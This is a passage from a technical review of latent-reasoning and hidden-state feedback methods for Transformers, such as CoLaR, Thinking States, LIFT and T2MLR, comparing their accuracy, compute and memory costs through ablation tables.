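If the embeddings are unrelated to one another, dividing their sum by $\sqrt{c}$ keeps the variance the same. Dividing by $c$, as in a plain average, would halve the variance for two embeddings and give the model inputs on an unfamiliar scale.

With groups of five tokens, a 50-token solution becomes ten vectors. CoLaR uses these vectors as inputs and trains an additional output of the model, the latent head, to predict the next vector. It also trains the normal output to predict a token drawn at random from the next group, so that the model learns what the vectors stand for. During training, the model makes all these predictions in parallel, and the group size varies so that the user can later choose how strongly to compress the reasoning. After training, the latent head produces the vectors one after another, and the normal output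 determines when the reasoning ends.

On four sets of school mathematics problems, CoLaR shortened reasoning by 53.3% compared with a written chain of thought, but accuracy fell by 4.8%. It was 14.1% more accurate than earlier latent methods with similar compression. The latent head predicts a mean and a spread for each vector and samples from that distribution, which makes reinforcement learning possible. Tan and colleagues added reinforcement learning because a model that imitates written solutions can hardly improve on them. It raised accuracy by up to 5.4% on a harder set of mathematics problems.

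CoLaR feeds back a compressed prediction of the words the model would have written, not a state from its deep layers. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinking States, a method that keeps the words readable and has the model reason while it is still reading the question. The model processes the input in small chunks. After each chunk, a one-layer network reads the states of a deep layer and writes a short thought, or nothing if none is needed. A second network compresses the thought into a state of fixed size, which the model adds to the next chunk at a shallow layer. The thoughts are never added to the text, so the text does not get longer.

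For training, Amos and colleagues need to know which thought belongs to which chunk. In the text "A coin's state is heads. Alice flips, then Bob flips," the thought "heads" belongs after the first sentence, "tails" after Alice's flip and "heads" again after Bob's. A fixed rule can assign the thoughts in simple tasks like this one. For other tasks, a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the earliest point where each step follows from the text. The correct thoughts then provide both the targets and the states, so the model can process all chunks at once.

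The gains were largest when the model had to track a changing state. Amos and colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models on problems with up to $N$ updates and tested them on problems with $N$ to 100 updates.

| Method | Coin flips, $N = 10$ | Coin flips, $N = 40$ | Variables, $N = 10$ | Variables, $N = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.7% | 59.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Written reasoning | 12.4% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 87.8% |
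| Thinking States | 98.4% | 100.0% | 33.8% | 97.7% |

After training on short problems, written reasoning did worse than guessing on coin flips, so the written chains apparently broke down on longer inputs. On GSM8K, Thinking States scored 42.2%, compared with 32.7% for Coconut and 60.5% for written reasoning in the same tests. Thinking States was 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning. On two-hop questions, Thinking States and written reasoning were equally accurate.

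Reading a question in order would then take one run per chunk. Amos and colleagues avoid most of these runs by first assuming that no chunk produces a thought and processing the whole question in parallel. They keep everything up to the first chunk that does, insert the resulting state and repeat the procedure for the rest. This gives exactly the same result as reading in order, and takes four runs if three chunks produce thoughts.

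Both methods need solved examples, and Thinking States also needs the position of each step. LIFT's teacher can produce a state for any text, so pretraining can use ordinary web pages.

### States from a search algorithm

Some tasks are simple enough for a program to list every intermediate result. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to train a model that reasons in soft tokens, a method called CoT2. In one task, the model must put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a sequence so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For the numbers 2, 1 and 4, the best total is $-2 - 1 + 4 = 1$.

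| After the number | Possible totals | Soft token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2, 2 | Half of each |
| 1 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | A quarter of each |
| 4 | – | The answer, 1 |

A written solution follows only one path, in this example −2, −3, 1, while the soft tokens contain every total that is still possible, and the model chooses one only at the end. Continuous thoughts search a network similarly in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, but in this method the training data specifies the content of each thought, with the soft tokens used as both targets and inputs.

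On problems with four numbers, a two-layer model trained this way answered 98.9% correctly, compared with 92.6% for Coconut and 84.9% for written reasoning. However, the soft tokens need enough dimensions to represent many combinations of signs at once. In a model with only 16-dimensional hidden states, including all 16 combinations gave 55.3% accuracy, no better than following the single correct path, while including the best eight gave 67.4%.

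Gozeten and colleagues also compared training on supplied soft tokens with training on the model's own. The supplied tokens worked better, even though the model has to rely on its own in use. This agrees with the caption experiment, where always training on the network's own words failed, and it suggests that good inputs during training can matter more than inputs that perfectly match those in later use. However, these chains were only a few steps long, so errors had little time to build up.

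### A teacher that trains alongside the student

LIFT's teacher is frozen, so its states may be hard for the student to reproduce. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (Kumar and Isola, 2026) instead trains the teacher and student together. Its student is a recurrent network rather than a Transformer with feedback, and must store all its information about the past in a fixed-size memory $m_t$.

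The teacher consists of two Transformers. An encoder reads the text up to position $t$ and compresses it into a memory, and a decoder has to predict the text that follows with only this memory to represent the past. The encoder therefore learns to keep what will matter later. The student network $f$ learns a single step, from one memory and the next token to the next memory, by minimising

$$\left\lVert f(m_t, x_{t+1}) - m_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

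The encoder can compute the memory for any position directly from the text, so the steps can run in parallel. The error in predicting each memory from the previous one also trains the encoder, which learns to produce memories that can be predicted this way. NextLat uses a similar error to shape a Transformer's states.

Joint training helped with information that becomes useful only much later. In one test, an item near the beginning of a sequence was needed at the end, but the decoder had to predict only one token ahead, so its error did not directly train the encoder to store the item early on. Joint training succeeded, while a version in which the student's error did not reach the encoder failed. The last memory has to contain the item, and the student can predict that memory only if the one before it contains the item too. Each round of joint training can therefore pass the requirement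 back one step without a gradient through the whole sequence, whereas a frozen teacher can't adapt its states in this way.

The mismatch between training and use also appears here. When the student runs on its own memories, they drift away from the encoder's. Kumar and Isola correct this in a second stage, where the student starts from its own memory but is trained to produce the encoder's next one, so it learns to correct the drift. This stage has to process the text in order, so they keep it short. LIFT's last 500 steps on S5 work similarly, with the student's own states as inputs and the teacher's predictions among the targets.

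After both stages, the student did better than backpropagation through time in all their synthetic tests. In one test, which required tracking a changing stack of items, the encoder did better than the student on sequences of the trained lengths but much worse on longer ones. The student had learned an update that it could keep applying, like LIFT with the recurrent teacher on S5. The encoder works in parallel and has a fixed depth, so it may be unable to compute some memories that a recurrent network could. Kumar and Isola expect that getting past these limits may require some further training with backpropagation through time.

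## Do models with feedback beat ordinary ones trained with the same compute?

Feedback models usually do better than ordinary Transformers when both train on the same number of tokens. At equal compute the gap is smaller, and sometimes the ordinary model does better. Parallel passes and teacher states both add computation to each training token, and an ordinary Transformer could use that computation to train on more text, which would also improve it.

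### What feedback adds to the cost of a token

Training an ordinary Transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the gradients. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that LIFT takes 1.42 to 1.44 times as much compute, including the teacher, the fusion layer and the extra passes at the end of training.

For the Full-bandwidth Transformer, Wang and colleagues calculate "token-equivalent compute" by multiplying the number of training tokens by the average number of passes. That average is 1.28 for their usual schedule and 1.5 for the one with three passes throughout the last quarter of training. T2MLR, which refines its middle layers 16 times, takes 2.28 times as much compute as ordinary training in a 30-layer model.

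The compute needed to train an ordinary model on 100 billion tokens would train LIFT on about 70 billion, the Full-bandwidth Transformer on 78 or 67 billion depending on the schedule, and T2MLR on 44 billion. To beat an ordinary model at equal compute, a feedback model has to gain more from feedback than it loses by training on fewer tokens.

### LIFT at three sizes

Tirosh and colleagues trained LIFT models with 135 million, 350 million and one billion parameters on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times as many as the widely used Chinchilla rule recommends. Each had a teacher of the same size, trained on about twice as much text. The table gives perplexity on held-out web text.

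| Model | 135M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 30.65 | 23.82 | 18.81 |
| Transformer, same tokens | 32.43 | 25.15 | 19.79 |
| Transformer, same compute | 31.04 | 24.32 | 19.17 |
| Distillation, same tokens | 31.77 | 24.52 | 19.40 |
| The teacher | 29.80 | 23.49 | 18.62 |

When trained on the same number of tokens, LIFT had 5.0% to 5.5% lower perplexity than the ordinary Transformer. With the same compute, the difference shrank to between 1.3% and 2.1%. At one billion parameters, training the ordinary model on 152 billion tokens instead of 107 billion removed almost two thirds of the difference.

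The remaining advantage is small but probably real. At 135 million parameters, three training runs of LIFT averaged 30.57 with a standard deviation of 0.08, while the compute-matched Transformer averaged 31.04 and hardly varied. The gap of 0.36 at one billion parameters is well above the variation between the small runs, but Tirosh and colleagues trained the larger models only once, so the variation at that size is unknown. LIFT was also ahead on all eleven kinds of text they tested, including books, code and scientific papers. At every size, the number of extra tokens an ordinary model needed to catch up grew during training.

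Scores on other tasks were less uniform. The table shows the models with one billion parameters. The last two columns measure how badly a model predicts the correct answer, in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Model | Multiple choice | Generated answers | Reference answers | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 52.5% | 35.0% | 0.772 | 1.99 |
| Transformer, same tokens | 50.5% | 32.9% | 0.808 | 2.03 |
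| Transformer, same compute | 51.6% | 34.8% | 0.792 | 2.07 |
| Distillation, same tokens | 52.0% | 34.8% | 0.781 | 1.95 |

The first three columns are averages over twelve groups of benchmarks. LIFT beat the compute-matched Transformer on nine of the twelve. It was slightly behind on trivia questions, one set of programming problems and a set of reasoning tasks with chain of thought. At 135 million parameters, most of the differences at equal compute were no larger than the variation between training runs.

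In the arithmetic task, the model has to answer sums such as 2 + 0 − 6 + 7 + 5 without writing out steps. Tirosh and colleagues report that LIFT gains most on tasks like this, where the answer takes several steps to derive. That holds for the two smaller models, but at one billion parameters the distilled model, which has no feedback, beat LIFT at every length from three numbers to ten. LIFT was ahead only on sums of two numbers. No model was good at the task. With four or more numbers, all of them answered fewer than 7% of the sums correctly, and the ordinary Transformer did worse after training on more text, so small differences here mean little.

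LIFT has a clearer lead in continuing patterns such as "2 4 6 8". With one billion parameters, it chose the right continuation in 72.1% of cases, compared with 67.6% for the compute-matched Transformer and 69.7% for the distilled model.

All these models were too weak for tests of longer reasoning. None solved more than about 3% of GSM8K, for example.

### The teacher's own training

The compute-matched budget includes the teacher's forward run over the text but not the compute used to train the teacher. Someone without a one-billion-parameter teacher would first have to train one on 222 billion tokens, then use the equivalent of another 152 billion on the student. The student would still predict text slightly worse than the teacher, which is an ordinary Transformer (a perplexity of 18.81 against 18.62), so training an ordinary model for longer would be the better choice.

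Tirosh and colleagues reply that many capable open models already exist, so LIFT can reuse computation that others have already done. This is fair if a suitable model exists with the same tokenizer, but it leaves open why one would train the student when the teacher is available. They also tried a one-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on four trillion tokens and had a perplexity of 17.31, but its student reached only 18.77. A seven-billion-parameter teacher with a perplexity of 14.97 produced a student with a perplexity of 18.85.

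A stronger teacher thus makes almost no difference. This helps LIFT in one way, since a modest teacher is enough and could serve many students. But LIFT would be most useful if a student could far outperform a teacher of its own size, for instance by training on much more text than the teacher did. Tirosh and colleagues have not tested this and list it as an open question.

Their accounting also contains a small error in the other direction, which slightly favours the ordinary model. Their program kept running the teacher in the last tenth of training, where LIFT doesn't use it, and they counted that compute towards LIFT's total. Without the mistake, the largest compute-matched Transformer would have trained on 148.8 billion tokens instead of 152.4 billion.

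### The Full-bandwidth Transformer at 400 billion tokens

Wang and colleagues tested larger training budgets and harder tasks. They trained feedback models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary models trained on up to one trillion. All the models were then trained on 12 billion tokens of longer texts and six billion tokens of instruction data. The table lists the models in order of pretraining compute. The feedback models processed the prompt in a single pass and used feedback only while generating text. HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks, and the models had three attempts at each task.

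| Model | Pretraining tokens | Token-equivalent compute | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 billion | 200 billion | 62.9% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| Feedback | 200 billion | 256 billion | 67.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary | 400 billion | 400 billion | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Feedback | 400 billion | 512 billion | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
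| Feedback | 400 billion | 600 billion | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Ordinary | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

The feedback model with the largest training budget beat the ordinary one trained on the same text in all four tests. It also beat the trillion-token model in both mathematics tests, using 60% as much compute. A second pass over the prompt raised the feedback model's scores to 73.1% on GSM8K, 48.8% on HumanEval and 42.3% on MBPP, while its MATH-500 score stayed about the same.

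None of the ordinary models used exactly the same compute as a feedback model, so the table has no direct comparison. We can estimate the missing scores by assuming that an ordinary model improves steadily with the logarithm of its compute. At 600 billion tokens, this gives an ordinary model about 69.2% on GSM8K, 46.8% on MATH-500, 47.1% on HumanEval and 41.0% on MBPP. The feedback model scores higher than these estimates on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MBPP, by at most 2.2 points, and lower on HumanEval. At 256 billion tokens, it scores higher than the estimates on all four tests, by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

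These margins are small for tests of this size. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and HumanEval has only 164 problems. The feedback models also used three passes throughout the two later training stages. The table excludes this extra compute, which is equivalent to training an ordinary model on another 36 billion tokens. The trillion-token model used batches four times as large as the others did, which may also have affected its scores.

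Before instruction tuning, feedback improved scores on GSM8K and the programming tests but not consistently on MATH-500. Even after tuning, Wang and colleagues found little difference between the models on tests of creative writing and instruction following. Their best results on plain text prediction required extra passes over the text at test time. With one or two extra passes, the feedback models matched ordinary ones trained on twice as many tokens, both in loss and on multiple-choice questions. This gain is larger than the extra training compute alone would explain, but reading each prompt takes two or three times as much compute.

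### A direct comparison at 135 million parameters

Tirosh and colleagues also compared LIFT with both T2MLR and the Full-bandwidth Transformer. All the models had the same 30-layer design with about 135 million parameters and trained on the same ten-billion-token sample of educational web pages. For the compute-matched comparison, each model was trained with the compute T2MLR needs for one pass through the sample, so methods that use less compute per token could train on parts of it again. The perplexities are averages over three training runs.

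| Model | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens | Tokens at equal compute | Perplexity at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 19.42 | 16.2 billion | 18.04 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 20.30 | 23.0 billion | 18.02 |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer, reimplemented | 20.40 | 17.8 billion | 18.58 |
| T2MLR | 19.92 | 10.0 billion | 19.92 |

At equal compute, LIFT and the ordinary Transformer differed in perplexity by only 0.02, which is within the variation between runs. LIFT was better at arithmetic and at generating answers. The other two feedback models did worse than the ordinary Transformer on everything except arithmetic.

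LIFT's teacher in this test was the ordinary Transformer trained on 23 billion tokens, the same model that LIFT tied with. Tirosh and colleagues therefore had to train an ordinary model to a perplexity of 18.02 before they could train a LIFT model that reached 18.04. They left out the alignment term so that any gain would come from feeding states back and not from distillation. LIFT might have done better with that term.

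The result for T2MLR is well supported. Tirosh and colleagues did not handicap it, because the version they trained was better than the one published by its developers, Cai and colleagues, which scored 21.55. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion. When they trained an ordinary Transformer for as long as T2MLR takes, it went through the data 2.24 times and averaged 45.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for T2MLR and 42.8% for an ordinary Transformer that went through the data once. They claim an advantage for T2MLR at equal data and equal inference compute, not at equal training compute. The advantage at equal data persisted in larger models and longer training. With about 370 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, for example, T2MLR averaged 54.8% and the ordinary model 52.8%.

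The result for the Full-bandwidth Transformer is much less certain. Tirosh and colleagues found that their version was worse than an ordinary Transformer even with equal tokens, which contradicts the original results. They wrote this version themselves because the original code was not yet public, and it differed in several ways. They trained every model with the same optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but it was not the one Wang and colleagues had used. They also left out depth scaling, a change to the layers that keeps the hidden state from growing too large, and fed back a rescaled state instead. Their model was about an eighth of the original size and trained on far less text. They also kept the plain beginnings in training, which Xiong and colleagues found to raise the loss when a model uses feedback throughout the text, as it did in this test.

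### Memory during training

Parallel passes also increase the intermediate results that training has to store. Tirosh and colleagues measured the peak memory per processor for the three feedback methods, again with 135 million parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens.

| Method | 4 texts at a time | 8 texts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 18.5 GB | 35.4 GB |
| T2MLR | 23.0 GB | 44.7 GB |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer, reimplemented | 32.1 GB | 62.9 GB |

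The Full-bandwidth Transformer needs the most memory because it keeps the results of all three passes. Only a few batches have three passes in the usual schedule, but the processor needs enough memory for them. T2MLR runs more passes, but only over six layers, and sends the gradient through just four. LIFT's teacher needs no gradients, so LIFT can discard the teacher's intermediate results at once. The teacher's weights still take up memory, and a teacher much larger than the student would reduce the advantage.

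The figures don't include an ordinary Transformer, so they don't show how much memory feedback adds in total. Developers can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results when calculating the gradient, though this takes extra computation. Wang and colleagues did this when they timed their training steps.

### How much text there is for each parameter

In most of these experiments, the ordinary model could use its extra compute to train on new text. Developers who have run out of good text must train on the same text again, and each repetition helps less than the one before. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares feedback with repeating the text. The paper comes from a different group than the Latent Recurrent Transformer.

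Their model adds the top state to the next input and needs no teacher. In 85% of training steps, it first runs over the text without gradients to produce the states, then runs again to learn from them. Training therefore takes about 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute, but only one pass stores its intermediate results. They trained models with 60 to 778 million parameters on 12.5 to 400 unique tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model. Most earlier comparisons used the same settings for both kinds, which can favour one of them.

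The outcome depended mainly on the amount of text per parameter. With a budget that lets an ordinary model go through its text twice, feedback changed the compute needed to reach the same loss as follows:

| Different tokens per parameter | Compute needed with feedback |
|---|---|
| 12.5 | 8% more |
| 100 | 15% to 18% less |
| 400 | 44% to 48% less |

Feedback began to save compute at about 33 tokens per parameter with this budget, and at about 75 if the ordinary model went through the text only once. Most current models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than that. Huang and colleagues found that the median ordinary model with one to ten billion parameters had trained on 1,040.

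To explain the pattern, they fitted one formula to the losses of both kinds of model:

$$L = E + \left[\left(\frac{A}{(vN)^{\alpha}}\right)^{q} + \left(\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{q}\right]^{1/q}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and $D$ the number of training tokens, with repeated ones counting for less. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $q$ are fitted constants. The first fraction shrinks as the model gets larger and the second as it is trained on more text. Since $q$ is about 3.75, the larger of the two dominates. The factor $v$ is 1 for an ordinary Transformer and between 1.10 and 1.19 for one with feedback, so feedback works like having 10% to 19% more parameters. But at equal compute, the feedback model is trained on fewer tokens, which lowers $D$. Feedback therefore helps only when the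 size of the model, rather than a lack of text, limits the loss. Huang and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 271 million parameters, and it then predicted the losses at 778 million to within 0.3%.

Saving nearly half the compute corresponds to only a small drop in loss, because a small model with plenty of text improves very slowly with further training. For a model with 100 million non-embedding parameters and 400 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives a loss about 0.02 nats lower with feedback at equal compute. This lowers perplexity by about 2%, similar to LIFT's advantage at 350 million and one billion parameters.

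These findings are hard to reconcile with the direct comparison at 135 million parameters. That comparison used about 94 unique tokens per non-embedding parameter and enough compute for an ordinary model to go through them 2.3 times. According to Huang and colleagues, a feedback model trained with parallel passes should win under these conditions, yet both that Tirosh and colleagues tested lost. T2MLR takes much more compute to train, which can explain its result. The reimplemented Full-bandwidth Transformer takes about as much compute as the model by Huang and colleagues, but it merges the state differently, starts using feedback only in the last quarter of training, and was not tuned separately. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. The Latent Recurrent Transformer, which also feeds back a hidden state, beat ordinary models at equal compute at sizes up to 2.1 billion parameters,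 so the negative result does not hold for parallel passes in general.

### Letting the ordinary model grow

All these comparisons keep the models at about the same size, but a developer can also spend the extra compute on a larger ordinary model, which then beats the one with feedback. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, feedback increased the compute per training token by 20% to 27% but helped only as much as adding 10% to 19% more parameters. Their formula predicts that an ordinary model enlarged to use the same compute would reach a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower on the same text, for every combination of size, text and compute that they used to fit the formula.

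The larger model also needs more compute and memory to run, because each generated token passes through more parameters and the key-value cache is bigger. Feedback shifts part of this load to training. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much text the model will generate after training and how much compute and memory feedback adds during generation.

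## Does the gain come from the wider channel?

Adding feedback to a model changes more than the width of its channel. Training takes extra computation and often includes an extra training signal, such as the teacher's predictions in LIFT or the losses on several passes in the Full-bandwidth Transformer. The returned states might also act as regularization, disturbing training in a way that improves the weights in general, as added noise sometimes does. Each of these could lower the loss even if the returned states gave the model no useful information.

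### Narrowing the channel in LIFT

A LIFT state contains the probabilities of the $k$ most probable next tokens. Tirosh and colleagues trained 135-million-parameter models with different values of $k$. With $k = 1$, the state identifies only the most probable token, so it works like a second token channel.

| Tokens in the state | Share of LIFT's gain over the token-matched Transformer | Perplexity relative to the compute-matched Transformer | Rise in perplexity when the same model runs without states |
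|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.16 higher | 0.40 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 higher | 1.36 |
| 128 | 86% | 0.14 lower | 1.70 |
| 1,024 (the standard setting) | 100% | 0.38 lower | 1.78 |
| 2,048 | 108% | 0.52 lower | 1.79 |

Wider states also bring a richer training signal, because $k$ sets how many of the teacher's predictions the alignment term compares one by one. Up to 1,024 tokens, however, most of the benefit comes from what the states contain when the model runs. If the training signal caused the gain, the models with wide states should stay ahead when they run without states, but they mostly did not. Without states, the perplexities of the five models differed by at most 0.48, and all were within 0.36 of the token-matched Transformer's. The exception is the step from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, which improved the model about equally with and without states.

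The experiment shows that a fuller list of predictions helps, but not how wide a channel has to be. The fusion layer receives a vector of 1,024 numbers whatever $k$ is, so the experiment varies only how much of the prediction the vector captures. A state with one token also uses a narrow channel poorly, because the most probable token is often the one that the model receives anyway. A model that could learn its own code might fit something more useful into a few bits, just as seven bits are enough to encode the arrangement of five objects. Tirosh and colleagues also trained only one model for each value of $k$.

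### Switching feedback off

The Full-bandwidth Transformer can generate text with or without feedback, using the same weights. Wang and colleagues compared the two modes after instruction tuning. In both, the model read the prompt in a single pass.

| Pretraining tokens | Average passes | Feedback | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1.28 | Off | 64.5% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 38.4% |
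| 200 billion | 1.28 | On | 67.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 39.8% |
| 400 billion | 1.28 | Off | 67.9% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| 400 billion | 1.28 | On | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
| 400 billion | 1.5 | Off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
| 400 billion | 1.5 | On | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |

Differences in training cannot explain these gains, because both modes use the same parameters. Extra computation at inference can hardly explain them either, since feedback adds less than 1% per token. The comparison is also fair to the mode without feedback, which received at least half the weight in every training step. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. All three models gained between 2.7 and 3.4 points, which is stronger evidence than a single gain of that size would be.

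Comparing the feedback-off scores with an ordinary model's scores shows what the training alone contributed. At 400 billion tokens, the ordinary model scored 68.4% on GSM8K, slightly above both feedback models with feedback off, so their advantage on that test comes entirely from using the returned states. At 200 billion tokens, the ordinary model scored 62.9% on GSM8K and 37.2% on HumanEval. With feedback off, the feedback model kept about a third of its lead on GSM8K and two thirds on HumanEval. HumanEval is a small test, so some of the remaining lead may be chance, but multi-pass training may also have improved the weights.

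LIFT allows the same test on ordinary text. Tirosh and colleagues replaced the states with the learned vector they use when withholding states in training. At 135 million parameters, this removed the whole perplexity gain over the token-matched Transformer. At one billion, it raised perplexity from 18.81 to 19.62, removing 83% of the gain. But a distilled model that never had the channel reached 19.40. By that comparison, the teacher's predictions can account for about 40% of the gain, and the channel accounts for the other 60%.

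On individual tasks, the training signal sometimes matters more. At 350 million parameters, LIFT continued patterns such as "2 4 6 8" correctly 64.4% of the time with states and 63.7% without them, compared with 58.4% for the token-matched Transformer. Without states, it also kept about three quarters of its advantage in arithmetic, measured in bits per byte. At one billion parameters and without states, its accuracy on the pattern task was 70.6%, still well above the ordinary model's 66.1%, but its advantage in bits per byte disappeared. These gains are therefore not clear evidence for the wider channel, although Tirosh and colleagues present such tasks as the ones where LIFT gains most.

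### What shallow layers can read

Wang and colleagues also tested whether feedback makes earlier information available in shallow layers. In one task, a short program states how many items are required and how many are complete. It is followed by up to 256 lines that don't affect the answer, then a final colon. A linear predictor uses the model's vector at the colon to predict whether the two numbers match. In another task, it predicts a bit set at the start.

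Ordinarily, the vector entering layer 1 at the colon is just the colon's embedding, so the predictor can do no better than chance. Merging in the top-layer state from the previous position raised accuracy to 99.6% on the first task and 100% on the second. Without this merging, the model needs several layers to make the same information readable at the colon.

This confirms that feedback gives shallow layers access to results they could not otherwise read. The design nearly guarantees this if the learned connection preserves the information. It apparently does, since the matrix that transforms the returned state has nearly full rank (1,530 out of 1,536) and the gates vary widely between tokens.

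In a harder task, the text assigns values to eight variables and overwrites them several times, and the model must give the latest value of one. A single feedback step at the end helped less when there were more overwrites, and feedback throughout the text worked best. Carrying a state along while reading therefore seems to provide a benefit that a summary at the end does not.

Wang and colleagues caution that probes can read information from a layer even when that information doesn't affect the model's output. The probe results support the explanation of how feedback could help, but the evidence that it does help comes from comparing results with feedback on and off.

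### What the teacher contributes

The compute for LIFT's extra forward pass through the teacher could be used in other ways. Tirosh and colleagues compared several at 135 million parameters, with three training runs each. The table shows the reduction in perplexity, so negative numbers mean a model did worse.

| Use of the extra computation | Gain over the token-matched Transformer | Gain over the compute-matched Transformer |
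|---|---|---|
| Teacher states as inputs and targets (LIFT) | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| The model's own states as inputs, no teacher | 1.40 | 0.01 |
| More text, no feedback | 1.39 | – |
| Teacher states as inputs only | 1.21 | −0.19 |
| Teacher states as targets only (distillation) | 0.63 | −0.77 |

Without any teacher, feedback achieved three quarters of LIFT's gain over the token-matched Transformer, so the teacher is not necessary for feedback to help. But an ordinary model gained just as much by using the same computation to train on more text. In this experiment, feedback was a better use of computation than more text only when it made full use of the teacher. This is why Tirosh and colleagues attribute 98% of LIFT's gain over the compute-matched Transformer to the teacher.

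The model trained with teacher states as inputs only failed because it learned to use the channel but not to produce good enough states for it. Its perplexity was 30.72 when it received the teacher's states, better than the compute-matched Transformer's 31.04, but 31.23 when it received its own. The alignment term trains the model to produce better states.

Distillation might have done worse because of poor settings, so Tirosh and colleagues tried three other versions. None was better, and LIFT's perplexity was 1.11 lower than that of the best distilled model. The teacher's predictions are a useful training signal, but using them only as targets helps less than training on more text.

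Perplexity shows the teacher's advantage more clearly than other tests do. At equal compute, most differences on downstream tasks were within the variation between runs. On arithmetic, the model trained on its own states had the same average as LIFT.

Better teachers barely improved the students trained with LIFT, which suggests that the method does not work mainly by transferring the teacher's knowledge. At 135 million parameters, replacing a teacher whose perplexity was 29.80 with one at 24.91 lowered the student's perplexity only from 30.65 to 30.40. At 350 million, a similar change lowered it from 23.82 to 23.78, and at one billion stronger teachers also made almost no difference. A likely reason is that the student has to produce its own states after training, so its own predictions limit the quality of those states.

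### When the model learns to use the channel

LIFT's last training phase, in which the student trains on its own states, contributes little by itself. Tirosh and colleagues took ordinary Transformers that had completed 90% of their training, added the fusion layer and ran only this phase. At 135 million parameters, the resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinary Transformer (32.53 against 32.43). At one billion, this phase alone gave 12% of LIFT's gain.

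The one-billion-parameter student that skipped this phase kept 73% of the gain. Its perplexity was 19.07, still below the compute-matched Transformer's 19.17. Shortening the phase from the last 10% of training to the last 5% did no harm. The student therefore learns to use the channel mainly while the teacher supplies the states, and then needs only a short time to adjust to its own states.

Adding feedback late can work much better with a different design. *The Temporal Residual* adds a second running sum to a pretrained model. Every part of every layer can read and write to it, and the model carries it from each token to the next. This adds 2,752 parameters to a model with 4.2 billion. In a comparison on 0.5 billion tokens of reasoning text, feeding the top state into the existing input reduced loss only about a fifth as much as this method did. LIFT's last phase may therefore do poorly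 on its own partly because of where the state enters, and not only because the training was short.

### Can a model's own states pay for their cost?

The tie between feeding back the model's own states and training on more text comes from one low-compute recipe, which feeds back probabilities and blocks the gradient between passes. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang and colleagues also block the gradient but feed back hidden states, and their models beat compute-matched Transformers when there is enough text per parameter. The two findings nearly agree at 100 tokens per parameter, the amount used to train LIFT's models. With that much text, read once, the largest feedback model by Huang and colleagues had a loss of 2.0413, compared with 2.0448 for the ordinary model. That difference would lower a perplexity of 31 by only about 0.1. Tirosh and colleagues did not train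 the teacher-free version of LIFT on more text per parameter or on repeated text, where its advantage might have been larger.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. *The Temporal Residual* reports that its model scored 3.6 points higher on competition mathematics after 0.5 billion fine-tuning tokens than an ordinary model did after 2 billion tokens and 1.4 times as much compute. On five broader benchmarks, the two designs were level at equal compute. The results depended heavily on the training recipe. A version trained with two passes had the lowest loss of eight recipes when tested with two passes, but was no more accurate than the ordinary model when generating text. LIFT's version without a teacher used two passes for most of its training, so its tie may reflect that recipe more than self-generated states in general.

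### Other ways to spend computation

Extra computation in training does not seem to fully explain the gain from feedback, since other ways of adding computation helped less. Cai and colleagues compared T2MLR with models that add pause tokens or repeat some or all of their layers, using the same number of parameters and training tokens. T2MLR had the best average on seven benchmarks. A model that ran its middle layers three times averaged 42.7%, no better than an ordinary Transformer at 42.8%. The evidence is limited because the models did not all use the same amount of computation.

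*The Temporal Residual* includes two more direct controls. Adding a second running sum without carrying it to the next token brought no gain, so the extra structure alone was not enough. In the other test, the feedback model had to answer GSM8K questions without visible reasoning. After training with filler tokens in place of part of the reasoning, it got 21% right when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The filler gave the same extra processing time to an ordinary model trained the same way and to the feedback model with its carried state set to zero, but neither improved.

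It is also hard to explain these results by regularization, because weights improved by regularization should help even when feedback is off. Regularization could still contribute to cases such as the Full-bandwidth Transformer's lead on HumanEval. If the returned state acted only as noise, its source should not matter. Huang and colleagues' Latent Recurrent Transformer worked best with the state from the immediately preceding position, and older states were less useful. The choice of layer mattered little. In a 20-layer model, returning the state from layer 12 gave 0.754 bits per byte, and the worst layer tested gave 0.757.

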